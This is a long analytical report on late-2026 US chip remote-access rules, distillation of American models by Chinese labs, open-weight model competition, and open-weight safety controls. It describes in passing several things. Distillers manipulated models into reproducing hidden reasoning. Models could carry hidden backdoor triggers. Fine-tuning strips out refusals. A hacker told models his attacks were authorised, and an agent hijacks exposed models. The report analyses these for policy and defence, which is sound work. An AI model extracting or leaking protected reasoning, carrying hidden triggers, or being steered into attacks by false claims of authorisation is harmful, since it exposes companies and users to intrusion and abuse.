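The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It also requires a licence to send them to a Chinese company's subsidiaries elsewhere. But a Chinese lab could still rent chips that someone else owned in, say, Malaysia, and use them over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its terms:

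1. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company based in China or with a Chinese parent.
2. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, either at one data centre or across several that work as one.
3. The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold.
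4. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
5. Shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Ai2 used more than that to train its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. A cluster at the threshold, running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, would take about seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Kimi K2.5. A Chinese lab can therefore still rent enough chips abroad for experiments, but not enough to train a leading model quickly.

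The rule restricts inference less than training. One server can answer a request by itself, so a lab could serve its customers from several unconnected data centres, whereas chips training a model have to exchange results constantly. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs may train models at home and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). American hosts can also keep running Kimi K3 for their own customers.

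The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen. The terms could still change, because the government is taking comments until 19 January.

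### How much the rule could delay new models

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that the vast majority of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came through foreign data centres, which played a vital part in training K3. Moonshot has already abandoned a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. At $4 to $8 per chip-hour, that money would have rented roughly 2,100 to 4,300 chips for a year.

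Because lag grows between releases, doubling the interval from six months to twelve would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the leaders on release day as before. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro and releases from other labs would reduce the effect on open-weight models as a group. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) warns that the next major model, Kimi K4, may slip to 2027. It would have been due around January 2027 on the old schedule, so a slip into 2027 isn't by itself much of a delay, though a release in July 2027 or later would be.

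Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the Business Times reports that the chip rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu has released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that if the United States strictly enforced its limits on remote access and smuggling and also stopped sales of Nvidia's H200, American computing power in 2027 would be twelve times what Chinese companies could use, instead of six times. Doubling the ratio would add about 4.6 months to the lag for followers relying on better methods alone. That figure is only a rough guide, because the ratio compares whole countries and one lab's share of its country's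 chips can change. For example, the Chinese government could give its best lab priority to protect it.

The rule also can't remove chips already in China. According to SemiAnalysis data reported by AIAIAI.FYI, restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached the country. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be about 750,000 chips, shared among many companies.

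### Chinese chips as a substitute

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, and Alibaba designs its own through its T-Head subsidiary, but these chips are far from replacing Nvidia's. Parekh reports that Nvidia's chips will provide more than 25 times as much total AI computing power as Huawei's in 2026. The gap reflects how few chips Huawei can make as well as how fast each one is.

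Chinese labs may have to use domestic chips anyway. In January the US government began allowing sales of the H200 to China under conditions, but Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy domestic ones. On 17 November Nvidia announced it was halting all sales to China. Beijing's policy worsens the chip shortage in the short run to give Chinese chipmakers customers.

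Over a longer period, chip production in China matters more than the details of the US rule. In Rhodium Group's strict-enforcement scenario, the American advantage in 2030 is seventeenfold if Chinese production grows slowly and fivefold, smaller than today's, if it grows quickly. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, which increases their dependence on domestic ones.

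### How distillation lowers a follower's costs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a developer wants its model to fix software bugs. The model could attempt each bug hundreds of times while a program checks which attempts work, but the developer would pay for all the failures. With distillation, the developer instead asks a stronger model to fix the bugs and trains its own model on the solutions. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks that company's terms of service, but Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that it isn't illegal.

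The solutions are more useful if they include the stronger model's reasoning, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic now hide most of their models' reasoning. OpenAI tested the effect by training copies of the same small model on either exact reasoning or the summaries that customers normally see. The copies trained on exact reasoning did better on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

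Distillation needs little data compared with the rest of training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the average answer had 5,000 tokens, the answers would total 80 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pool from which Ai2 drew Olmo 3's first-stage training data. At $25 per million tokens, they would have cost $2 million, a small fraction of what K3 might have cost to train. Distillation can't replace the first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, but it can save much of the expensive work that follows.

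### Accusations and defences

The accusations became more serious after Moonshot unveiled K3. In July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's technology without permission. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first seen in early July, that manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) accused Zhipu of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models.

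Detailed public replies from the accused labs are hard to find. Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the delay to GLM-5.5. Artzi notes that some outside researchers doubt the recent accusations because of the timeline and because distillation may not be effective enough, while others find evidence for them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. This supports the claim that distillation is common in China, but not any particular accusation against K3.

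Both American companies say their defences now work much better.

| Company | What it changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Restricted access to Claude's reasoning | Distillers collect 90–99% less data |
| OpenAI | Trained models to protect their reasoning, and scans the text they send to other software for leaks | Success rate of one kind of attack fell from 54.0% to 0.2% |
| OpenAI | Drops earlier reasoning if a user edits the conversation before it | Not reported separately |
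| OpenAI | Closes whole networks of linked accounts | Thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week |

The OpenAI results come from *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November, as described by 新智元 and O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra on its own tests, so a determined human attacker might do better than 0.2%. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, so its figures would improve if some distillers learned to look like ordinary customers, even if they continued distilling. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't prevent anyone from training on the final answers.

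According to Parekh, Chinese researchers say that the latest GPT and Claude models also put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give worse answers to suspicious accounts. O'Shei objects that hiding the models' reasoning also hurts ordinary customers, who pay for that reasoning and need to see it to notice when an agent is going wrong.

### How much of open models' progress distillation explains

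It is unlikely that most of K3's ability comes from Claude Fable 5, given the dates. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July, and Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 for most of June, so Moonshot had at most about eighteen days of public access to Fable 5, mostly at the end of K3's development. Older Claude models could have contributed more.

Estimates suggest that training Kimi K2.5 took only about a fifth as much computation as one would expect for a model close to GPT-5, even after allowing for general progress in methods. Distillation could explain the difference, but so could other factors.

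The most useful estimate comes from an internal discussion at DeepSeek in October, Parekh reports. Researchers there estimated that if distillation became impossible, the gap between the best US and Chinese models would grow to nine months, from between three and six. This would mean that distillation shortens the gap by three to six months. The researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate in an internal discussion, but the figure reached the public third-hand and seems to be an informed guess rather than a measurement.

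Kimi K3.1 Pro is an early test of the defences against distillation that OpenAI and Anthropic tightened in September. It appeared after the change and was only 64 days behind closed models when Moonshot published the weights, but Moonshot could have trained it on data collected earlier. GLM-5.5 should be more informative. A person familiar with that model told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for its delay.

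Chip limits and anti-distillation measures reinforce each other, because labs use distillation partly to make up for a lack of chips. Adding Rhodium's doubling of the computing gap to the DeepSeek estimate would put the best Chinese models almost fourteen months behind. That is close to a worst case, because Chinese labs can still buy training data, adopt published methods and use the chips they have. If the claims about distillation are right, closed labs have been paying for part of open models' development, as Artzi points out, and someone else would have to pay for it in future.

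### What Washington considered

Chip limits and safeguards against distillation make Chinese models harder to build, and the US government has also considered making them harder for Americans to use. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays a July report by Axios on the options.

| Measure | How it would work | Position in July |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | The Commerce Department adds Chinese labs to its trade blacklist | Commerce had studied it in 2025; officials favoured using the threat |
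| Procurement limits | The government discourages Chinese models through its own purchasing | Favoured |
| Security warnings | The National Security Agency or White House cyber office warns businesses about risks | Favoured |
| Liability for hosts | US hosts guarantee the models' security and pay if someone compromises them | Earlier proposal that went nowhere |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce targets Chinese open models as a risk to US technology | Earlier drafts that went nowhere |

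Officials who were worried about innovation had stopped the earlier proposals. By July several of those officials had left, and one source described the new approach as "slower and more durable" than a ban.

Adding a Chinese lab to the Entity List wouldn't directly stop Americans from using its models, because the list limits what they can export to the company, and downloading weights is an import. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but American companies such as Coinbase still use its GLM models. Listing Moonshot could still deter large hosts from signing its licence. Making hosts liable would probably reduce use more, because many American customers reach Chinese models through hosts, and a host can't easily prove that a model is safe.

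One security worry is that a Chinese developer could hide a backdoor in a model, for example by training it to write insecure code when it sees a certain phrase. Running the model in the United States keeps customers' data away from China but doesn't remove a backdoor, and testers may never try the phrase that triggers it. *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang called widespread fears of Chinese backdoors a misconception. Nvidia benefits when more companies run models, so his assurance isn't independent. Officials also argue that buying a distilled model rewards theft, which is a reason to penalise its developer even if the model is safe.

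In July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and Mistral, signed "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter arguing that the United States needs an open ecosystem to keep its lead. OpenAI signed a few days later, although Prior reports that it had been lobbying for tighter restrictions on open-weight releases. Anthropic and Amazon didn't sign. The letter's case for American open models is compatible with limits on Chinese ones. Nvidia's Jensen Huang went further and told Axios that American companies should be free to use Chinese models. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

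By early December the government had acted on chips but does not appear to have barred American companies from using or hosting Chinese models. Amazon and Microsoft were offering K3 in November. Commerce added seven companies to the Entity List that month, but they were Southeast Asian firms. One was Megaspeed, a data-centre company that officials suspect of selling Chinese customers access to US chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). The November rule also formally removed an American control on exporting certain model weights, which the government had said in 2025 it would not enforce.

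Washington hasn't clearly committed itself to open models either. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that an August White House strategy lists 15 critical areas of technology, including AI with 12 subfields, but never mentions open weights. The strategy says its lists aren't complete.

A ban on hosting Chinese models would reduce their use faster than their supply, because hosts could switch to other models within weeks. Moonshot would lose any payments from American hosts, but it could still publish its weights and sell subscriptions elsewhere.

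### Beijing's policy on publication

China's government has encouraged open models in general terms. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI Plus" plan called for a thriving open-source ecosystem and support for open-source communities. No publicly known rule limits the release of weights, and Moonshot published its strongest model in November 2026.

Beijing could start limiting the publication of model weights. It already controls exports of some technologies, including certain recommendation algorithms, so this would have some precedent. It might be more likely to do so if a Chinese lab took the world lead, because publishing the weights would then give American competitors something they lacked. US chip controls make such a lead less likely by keeping Chinese labs behind. They may therefore help preserve one of the labs' reasons to publish, while also making it harder for them to build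 models worth publishing.

### Who else could supply open models

American companies released several open-weight models in late 2026. Lambert gives rough scores on Artificial Analysis' main index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on that index in October, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

| Developer | Model | Release | Parameters | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ergo | December 2026 | About 1 trillion | About 38; best American open-weight model |
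| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | – | Close to GLM-5.3, in the low 30s |
| Reflection AI | Beam | October 2026 | – | Probably below Inkling 2 Small |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 4 Super | Due early 2027 | – | Unreleased |
| Mistral, France | Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | Large, but a year old |
| Swiss public institutions | Apertus | September 2025 | 70 billion | Much smaller than the leaders |

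Lambert said that Inkling 2 Small was the best American open model before Ergo. Beam had come out a month earlier, so this implies that Beam ranks below Inkling 2 Small. Ergo should also be easier to host than K3.1 Pro, because it has a fairly standard design and just over a third as many parameters.

Europe has no obvious replacement for the Chinese labs. Mistral is its strongest commercial developer of open models. Membership of Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition gives Mistral access to more resources, but also means that part of Europe's contribution will appear in an American company's models.

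If every Chinese model had disappeared on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo would have been the best open-weight model, and the lag behind closed models would have grown from 93 days to 177. Ergo had been released only two days earlier, and without it the lag would have been even longer. In practice, K3.1 Pro will remain available. Closed developers took 84 days to get from Ergo's level to K3.1 Pro's on the Progress Index. At the same pace, American open-weight developers would catch up with K3.1 Pro in late February 2027, but they haven't yet shown they can keep that pace. Amazon surprised observers by releasing Ergo at all, and Nvidia hasn't finished Nemotron 4 Super.

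## Safety controls that are lost when weights are published

The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, look for suspicious requests and switch the model off. These server-side controls work only while the developer or a host runs the model, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. The weights carry only the safeguards built into the model, such as refusals of some requests, and further training can remove those refusals.

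| Control | With a closed model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The developer gives sensitive abilities only to approved customers | Anyone can download the model, and users can ignore licence terms about who may use it |
| Monitoring | The developer keeps records of requests and searches them for misuse | The developer sees only its own service, hosts may watch theirs, and nobody sees private use |
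| Filters | Separate software blocks dangerous requests and answers | Each host chooses its own filters, and private users need not have any |
| Usage limits | The developer caps how much a customer can use | Users are limited only by their hardware and money |
| Closing accounts | An abusive customer loses access | The customer can go to another host or run a copy |
| Corrections | The developer fixes the model or its filters for everyone at once | The developer can publish a better version, but users can keep the old one |
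| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The developer can stop distributing the model, but existing copies still work |

Hosts could keep some of these controls. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a host knows which models it is running, so a developer could arrange for the host to monitor or block some uses. These checks might cover much of the traffic to the largest models, since few people own a server that can hold Kimi K3. But an attacker can look for the host with the weakest checks, or rent chips from a cloud company and run the model without a host.

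### How Claude Fable 5 depends on a server

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

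Anthropic also offers Fable 5's underlying model, without the cybersecurity classifiers, to a small group of approved organisations as Claude Mythos 5. The public version therefore differs from the one Anthropic considers too dangerous for most people mainly in the software around the model. If Anthropic published Fable 5's weights, anyone who downloaded them would have something close to Mythos 5.

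The classifiers seem to work well, though not perfectly. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful uses, and didn't find one. AISI made progress towards one in a short test. The controls also have drawbacks for honest customers. The classifiers block some harmless requests, and Anthropic keeps all traffic to the model for 30 days, which a hospital with confidential records might not accept.

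### Why publication can't be undone

Fable 5 also shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a closed model. Anthropic received the June export-control order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationalities, so it cut off everyone that day.

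The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that before restoring access, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Every customer got the new classifier at once, and nobody could keep using the model without it. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

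If Moonshot found a similar fault in Kimi K3.1 Pro, it could publish corrected weights and ask download sites to remove the old ones, but people who already had the old weights could still run them and pass them on. Meta tried to control who received the first LLaMA in 2023, but users shared the weights without its permission.

A developer that is unsure whether a model is safe can delay publishing its weights, but it can't take them back after publishing them. This irreversibility is a reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before launching a closed service. It is also why open weights appeal to customers who don't want to depend on a single supplier.

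Withdrawing Fable 5 for 19 days did little to keep the reported ability from attackers. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the fault, but if its tests were right, anyone could have done the same with K2.7 during that time.

### Marginal risk

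Marginal risk is the harm that an open-weight model adds beyond what people can already cause with closed models, web searches and existing tools. Suppose criminals would break into 100 companies a year without a new open-weight model and 110 with it. The marginal risk is 10 break-ins a year. If defenders used the same model to prevent 15 break-ins a year, publishing it would reduce the total from 100 to 95.

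Kapoor and colleagues put this idea at the centre of the debate in 2024. They proposed assessing each kind of misuse in six steps:

1. Identify who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could reduce the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

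They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. For example, a study might show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses but not check whether the same information is on Wikipedia.

In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, but open image models made it much easier for non-experts, who could use versions adapted to depict a particular person. Some of these models could run on a phone, and there had already been victims. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models.

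The judgement about software flaws is now out of date. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on more capable models not drastically changing the balance between attackers and defenders. Newer evaluations haven't fully replaced that judgement. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found in November that most of these evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what was already available. It adds that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm a model will eventually cause, since people can modify it later.

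Marginal risk can also be misleading when models improve in small steps. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release will look acceptable, even though ten releases together may add a lot of risk. An evaluator can avoid this by also comparing each model with the models available a year or two earlier.

### What government tests found

Open-weight models improved quickly at hacking in 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks. Closed models began solving parts of it in early 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 did so that summer.

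The table compares three government evaluations: CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in software that Chrome uses to run web pages and scores how far it gets in turning them into attacks.

| Open-weight model | Tester | Result | Safeguards |
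|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 21% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Mythos Preview | Refused most openly malicious requests, but none of ten attack-building tasks |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 32% on ExploitBench; completed a simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts | Did not prevent hacking tasks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Completed a different network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for Mythos 5 | No refusals |

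Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage of ExploitBench, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that stage for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

K3.1 Pro did much better, though on different tests. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that it also completed a harder version of the network once, while Mythos 5 came close but failed. Ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better. Neither could break into AISI's hardest network, though two of OpenAI's closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had done so. The networks had no human defenders, so the results don't show that K3.1 Pro could break into a well-defended company.

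Tests of biological knowledge are less informative. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than American models, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without a host's filters, while the American models had their usual safeguards.

### Documented misuse

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to hack at least 14 companies. He gave the models vague instructions, and they worked out much of the attack. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He had told the models that the work was authorised, and they had no way to check.

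These models had weaker filters than Fable 5, but the case shows that closed models can be misused too, and any comparison with open-weight models should account for that. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. If so, publishing Qwen added little to what this hacker could do, but it removed any chance of the developer noticing him and closing his account.

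Many people want models without safeguards. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). The site took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. The count shows that removing safeguards is common, but it doesn't show how many attacks followed. Some people use these models to write fiction or test their own systems.

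Criminals don't always need to pay for a server. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models people have left exposed online and uses them to steal passwords and other credentials.

The small number of documented attacks with open-weight models is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because the public record probably understates misuse of these models. The developer of a closed model can find criminals in its own logs and report them, but a developer gets no such logs when someone runs its model privately. Investigators learned about the Addis Ababa hacker because they obtained files from a server he was using.

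### The argument for restricting publication

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 revived calls to restrict open-weight models. The argument has four premises:

1. Models like Mythos can do serious damage by finding and exploiting software flaws.
2. Open-weight models will gain the same abilities after a delay.
3. Nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published them.
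4. Defenders won't have fixed enough of the flaws by then.

If all four are true, the argument goes, developers shouldn't publish models with these abilities, and governments should stop them if necessary.

Sceptics doubted that Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* reports that the security researcher Stanislav Fort tested eight existing models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities, and all eight found it. But Fort already knew which flaw he was looking for, and finding an unknown one in a whole operating system is harder. Finding a flaw is also different from exploiting it. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57% and Opus 4.8 38%, so the first premise has some support beyond Anthropic's own claims.

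Lambert replied to the wider argument that month in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He noted that people had also called open models extremely dangerous after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that the fear had passed both times. But he found the threat to computer systems more tangible, and accepted that it might make publishing some models "morally grey".

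His main reply to the second premise was that an open-weight Mythos would be hard to build and expensive to run. He guessed that it would have about 8 trillion parameters and need around a hundred H100 chips, which would cost about $10,000 a day. Few attackers could afford that, even if anyone could download the weights. He was unsure how much expert knowledge Anthropic had put into Mythos, but thought open-weight models could stay fairly close in coding, which developers can improve with public data.

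The December tests weaken Lambert's argument about cost. A server large enough to run K3.1 Pro rents for about $770 a day, less than a tenth of his estimate. Attackers can also pay a host by the token. AISI spent about $42 on each successful attack. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, so the second premise has held on at least some tests.

Critics accept that copies can't be recalled, but they question whether restrictions would keep dangerous models from attackers. Uren calls trying to do so "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on security instead. Lambert warns that if the United States stopped building the best open models, another country would take the lead and the United States would lose its influence over them. An American ban on publishing weights also wouldn't have applied to Moonshot, which is based in Beijing.

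Some restrictions could still be useful. Only a few companies can train a model as capable as K3.1 Pro, so an agreement that included the leading Chinese labs could delay the next one. That delay would be valuable if defenders used it well. But a restriction that bound only American developers would mainly take American models away from defenders.

The fourth premise is the hardest to judge. Selected organisations got Mythos Preview about seven months before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, which gave them time to find and fix flaws in important software. But a fix protects only those who install it, and attackers need just one flaw that a company has missed. In April, Lambert said he didn't know how much defenders could repair in a few months or which flaws they would never fix, and nobody has published a reliable answer since.

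Open weights can also help defenders prepare. A company outside Anthropic's programme can adapt an open-weight model to test its own systems without sending details of its weaknesses to anyone else or having a classifier mistake its work for an attack. When the US government's order took effect in June, approved defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and by the end of the month only some American organisations had it back. Lambert considers it untenable to depend on one private company for the security of essential infrastructure.

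Closed models also raise a broader worry about concentrated power. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer of a closed model alone decides how it may behave, which matters more as people rely on AI for more of what they do. Many products that depend on the same model may also all fail in the same way. Researchers need stable copies of a model to repeat experiments, and access to its weights to study how it works. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research, although it also warns about the risks of publishing them.

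Most of these benefits don't require developers to publish every dangerous capability. Researchers can learn a lot from a model that is mediocre at hacking, and companies can use one to sort email. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) therefore recommends controlling specific high-risk capabilities instead of entire models. Lambert opposes a general ban but would consider regulating narrow capabilities if defenders turned out to be unprepared.

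The December results strengthen the case for delaying the release of weights for any model clearly better at hacking than K3.1 Pro, at least until defenders have had time to use the model. They also weaken the case for withholding another model at the same level, because attackers can already download K3.1 Pro.

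## Safety measures that still work for open models

A developer's best opportunities to make an open model safe come before it publishes the weights, when it chooses the training data, tests the model and decides when to release it. After publication, it can only ask others to help. Hosts, download sites and governments can still limit some uses, and defenders can prepare for the rest.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

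A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge in its weights, and a little fine-tuning can make it accessible again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that even safeguards designed to resist tampering withstood only a few hundred steps of fine-tuning by independent testers, with each step training the model on a small batch of text.

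An attacker can't restore knowledge that a model never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They wanted models that knew little about biological weapons but were otherwise normal. Their full filter had two stages:

1. A program looked for key terms such as "pathogen" and flagged documents that contained at least two. About 92% of documents passed without further checks.
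2. A small AI classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the flagged documents and removed those that seemed dangerous.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that are closely related to dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. On a harder version of the test, which didn't let models compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

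O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the added safeguards but did not affect the filtered models. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own work is therefore less likely to remove a safeguard by accident.

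Ten thousand steps is still not much of an obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $140 at $4 per chip-hour. The data may be harder to get. The WMDP documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and an attacker would need material more dangerous than WMDP's.

Filtering also can't prevent a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but it failed once attackers also fine-tuned the model. Someone who can find the right paper needs a model less, although an agent that searches thousands of papers could still save that person a lot of work.

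Filtering works best for scientific facts that appear in a small part of the training data. It doesn't reliably prevent a model from writing abusive text, for example. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. K3.1 Pro's hacking results make this a serious gap.

Newer methods make filtered models harder to retrain. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed medical text from the training data and repeatedly adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. An attacker retraining a billion-parameter model then needed more than twenty times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as when the data had only been filtered. If the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models took twenty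 times as long, the computing would still cost less than $3,000, but a criminal might struggle to find enough dangerous text.

It is less clear how well filtering works in very large models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested it on models with up to 3 billion parameters that learn patterns in proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but not at other tasks, and the effect was stronger in larger models. This is encouraging but may not apply to Kimi K3, which is a different kind of model with nearly a thousand times as many parameters. Casper and colleagues also report that one attempt at filtering did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

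### Testing the most dangerous version of a model

A developer that tests only the model it plans to publish can miss dangerous abilities that others could add by fine-tuning. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned private copies to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) found that these copies were less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

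These results helped persuade OpenAI to publish the weights. The company had a commercial interest in the outcome, but it also had better training tools than most attackers. But a test like this can't establish how capable a model could eventually become, because fine-tuning methods improve and people connect old models to new tools.

Few developers seem to have copied OpenAI. Casper and colleagues, whose survey mostly covers models from 2025, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Zhipu and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, calls the tests necessary and says developers should repeat them after any important change to a model's training, design or tools.

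Governments have also tested open-weight models, but sometimes too late to affect the release. AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro came about a month after Moonshot published the weights. If AISI had found the same hacking abilities before the release, Moonshot could have delayed it or warned defenders.

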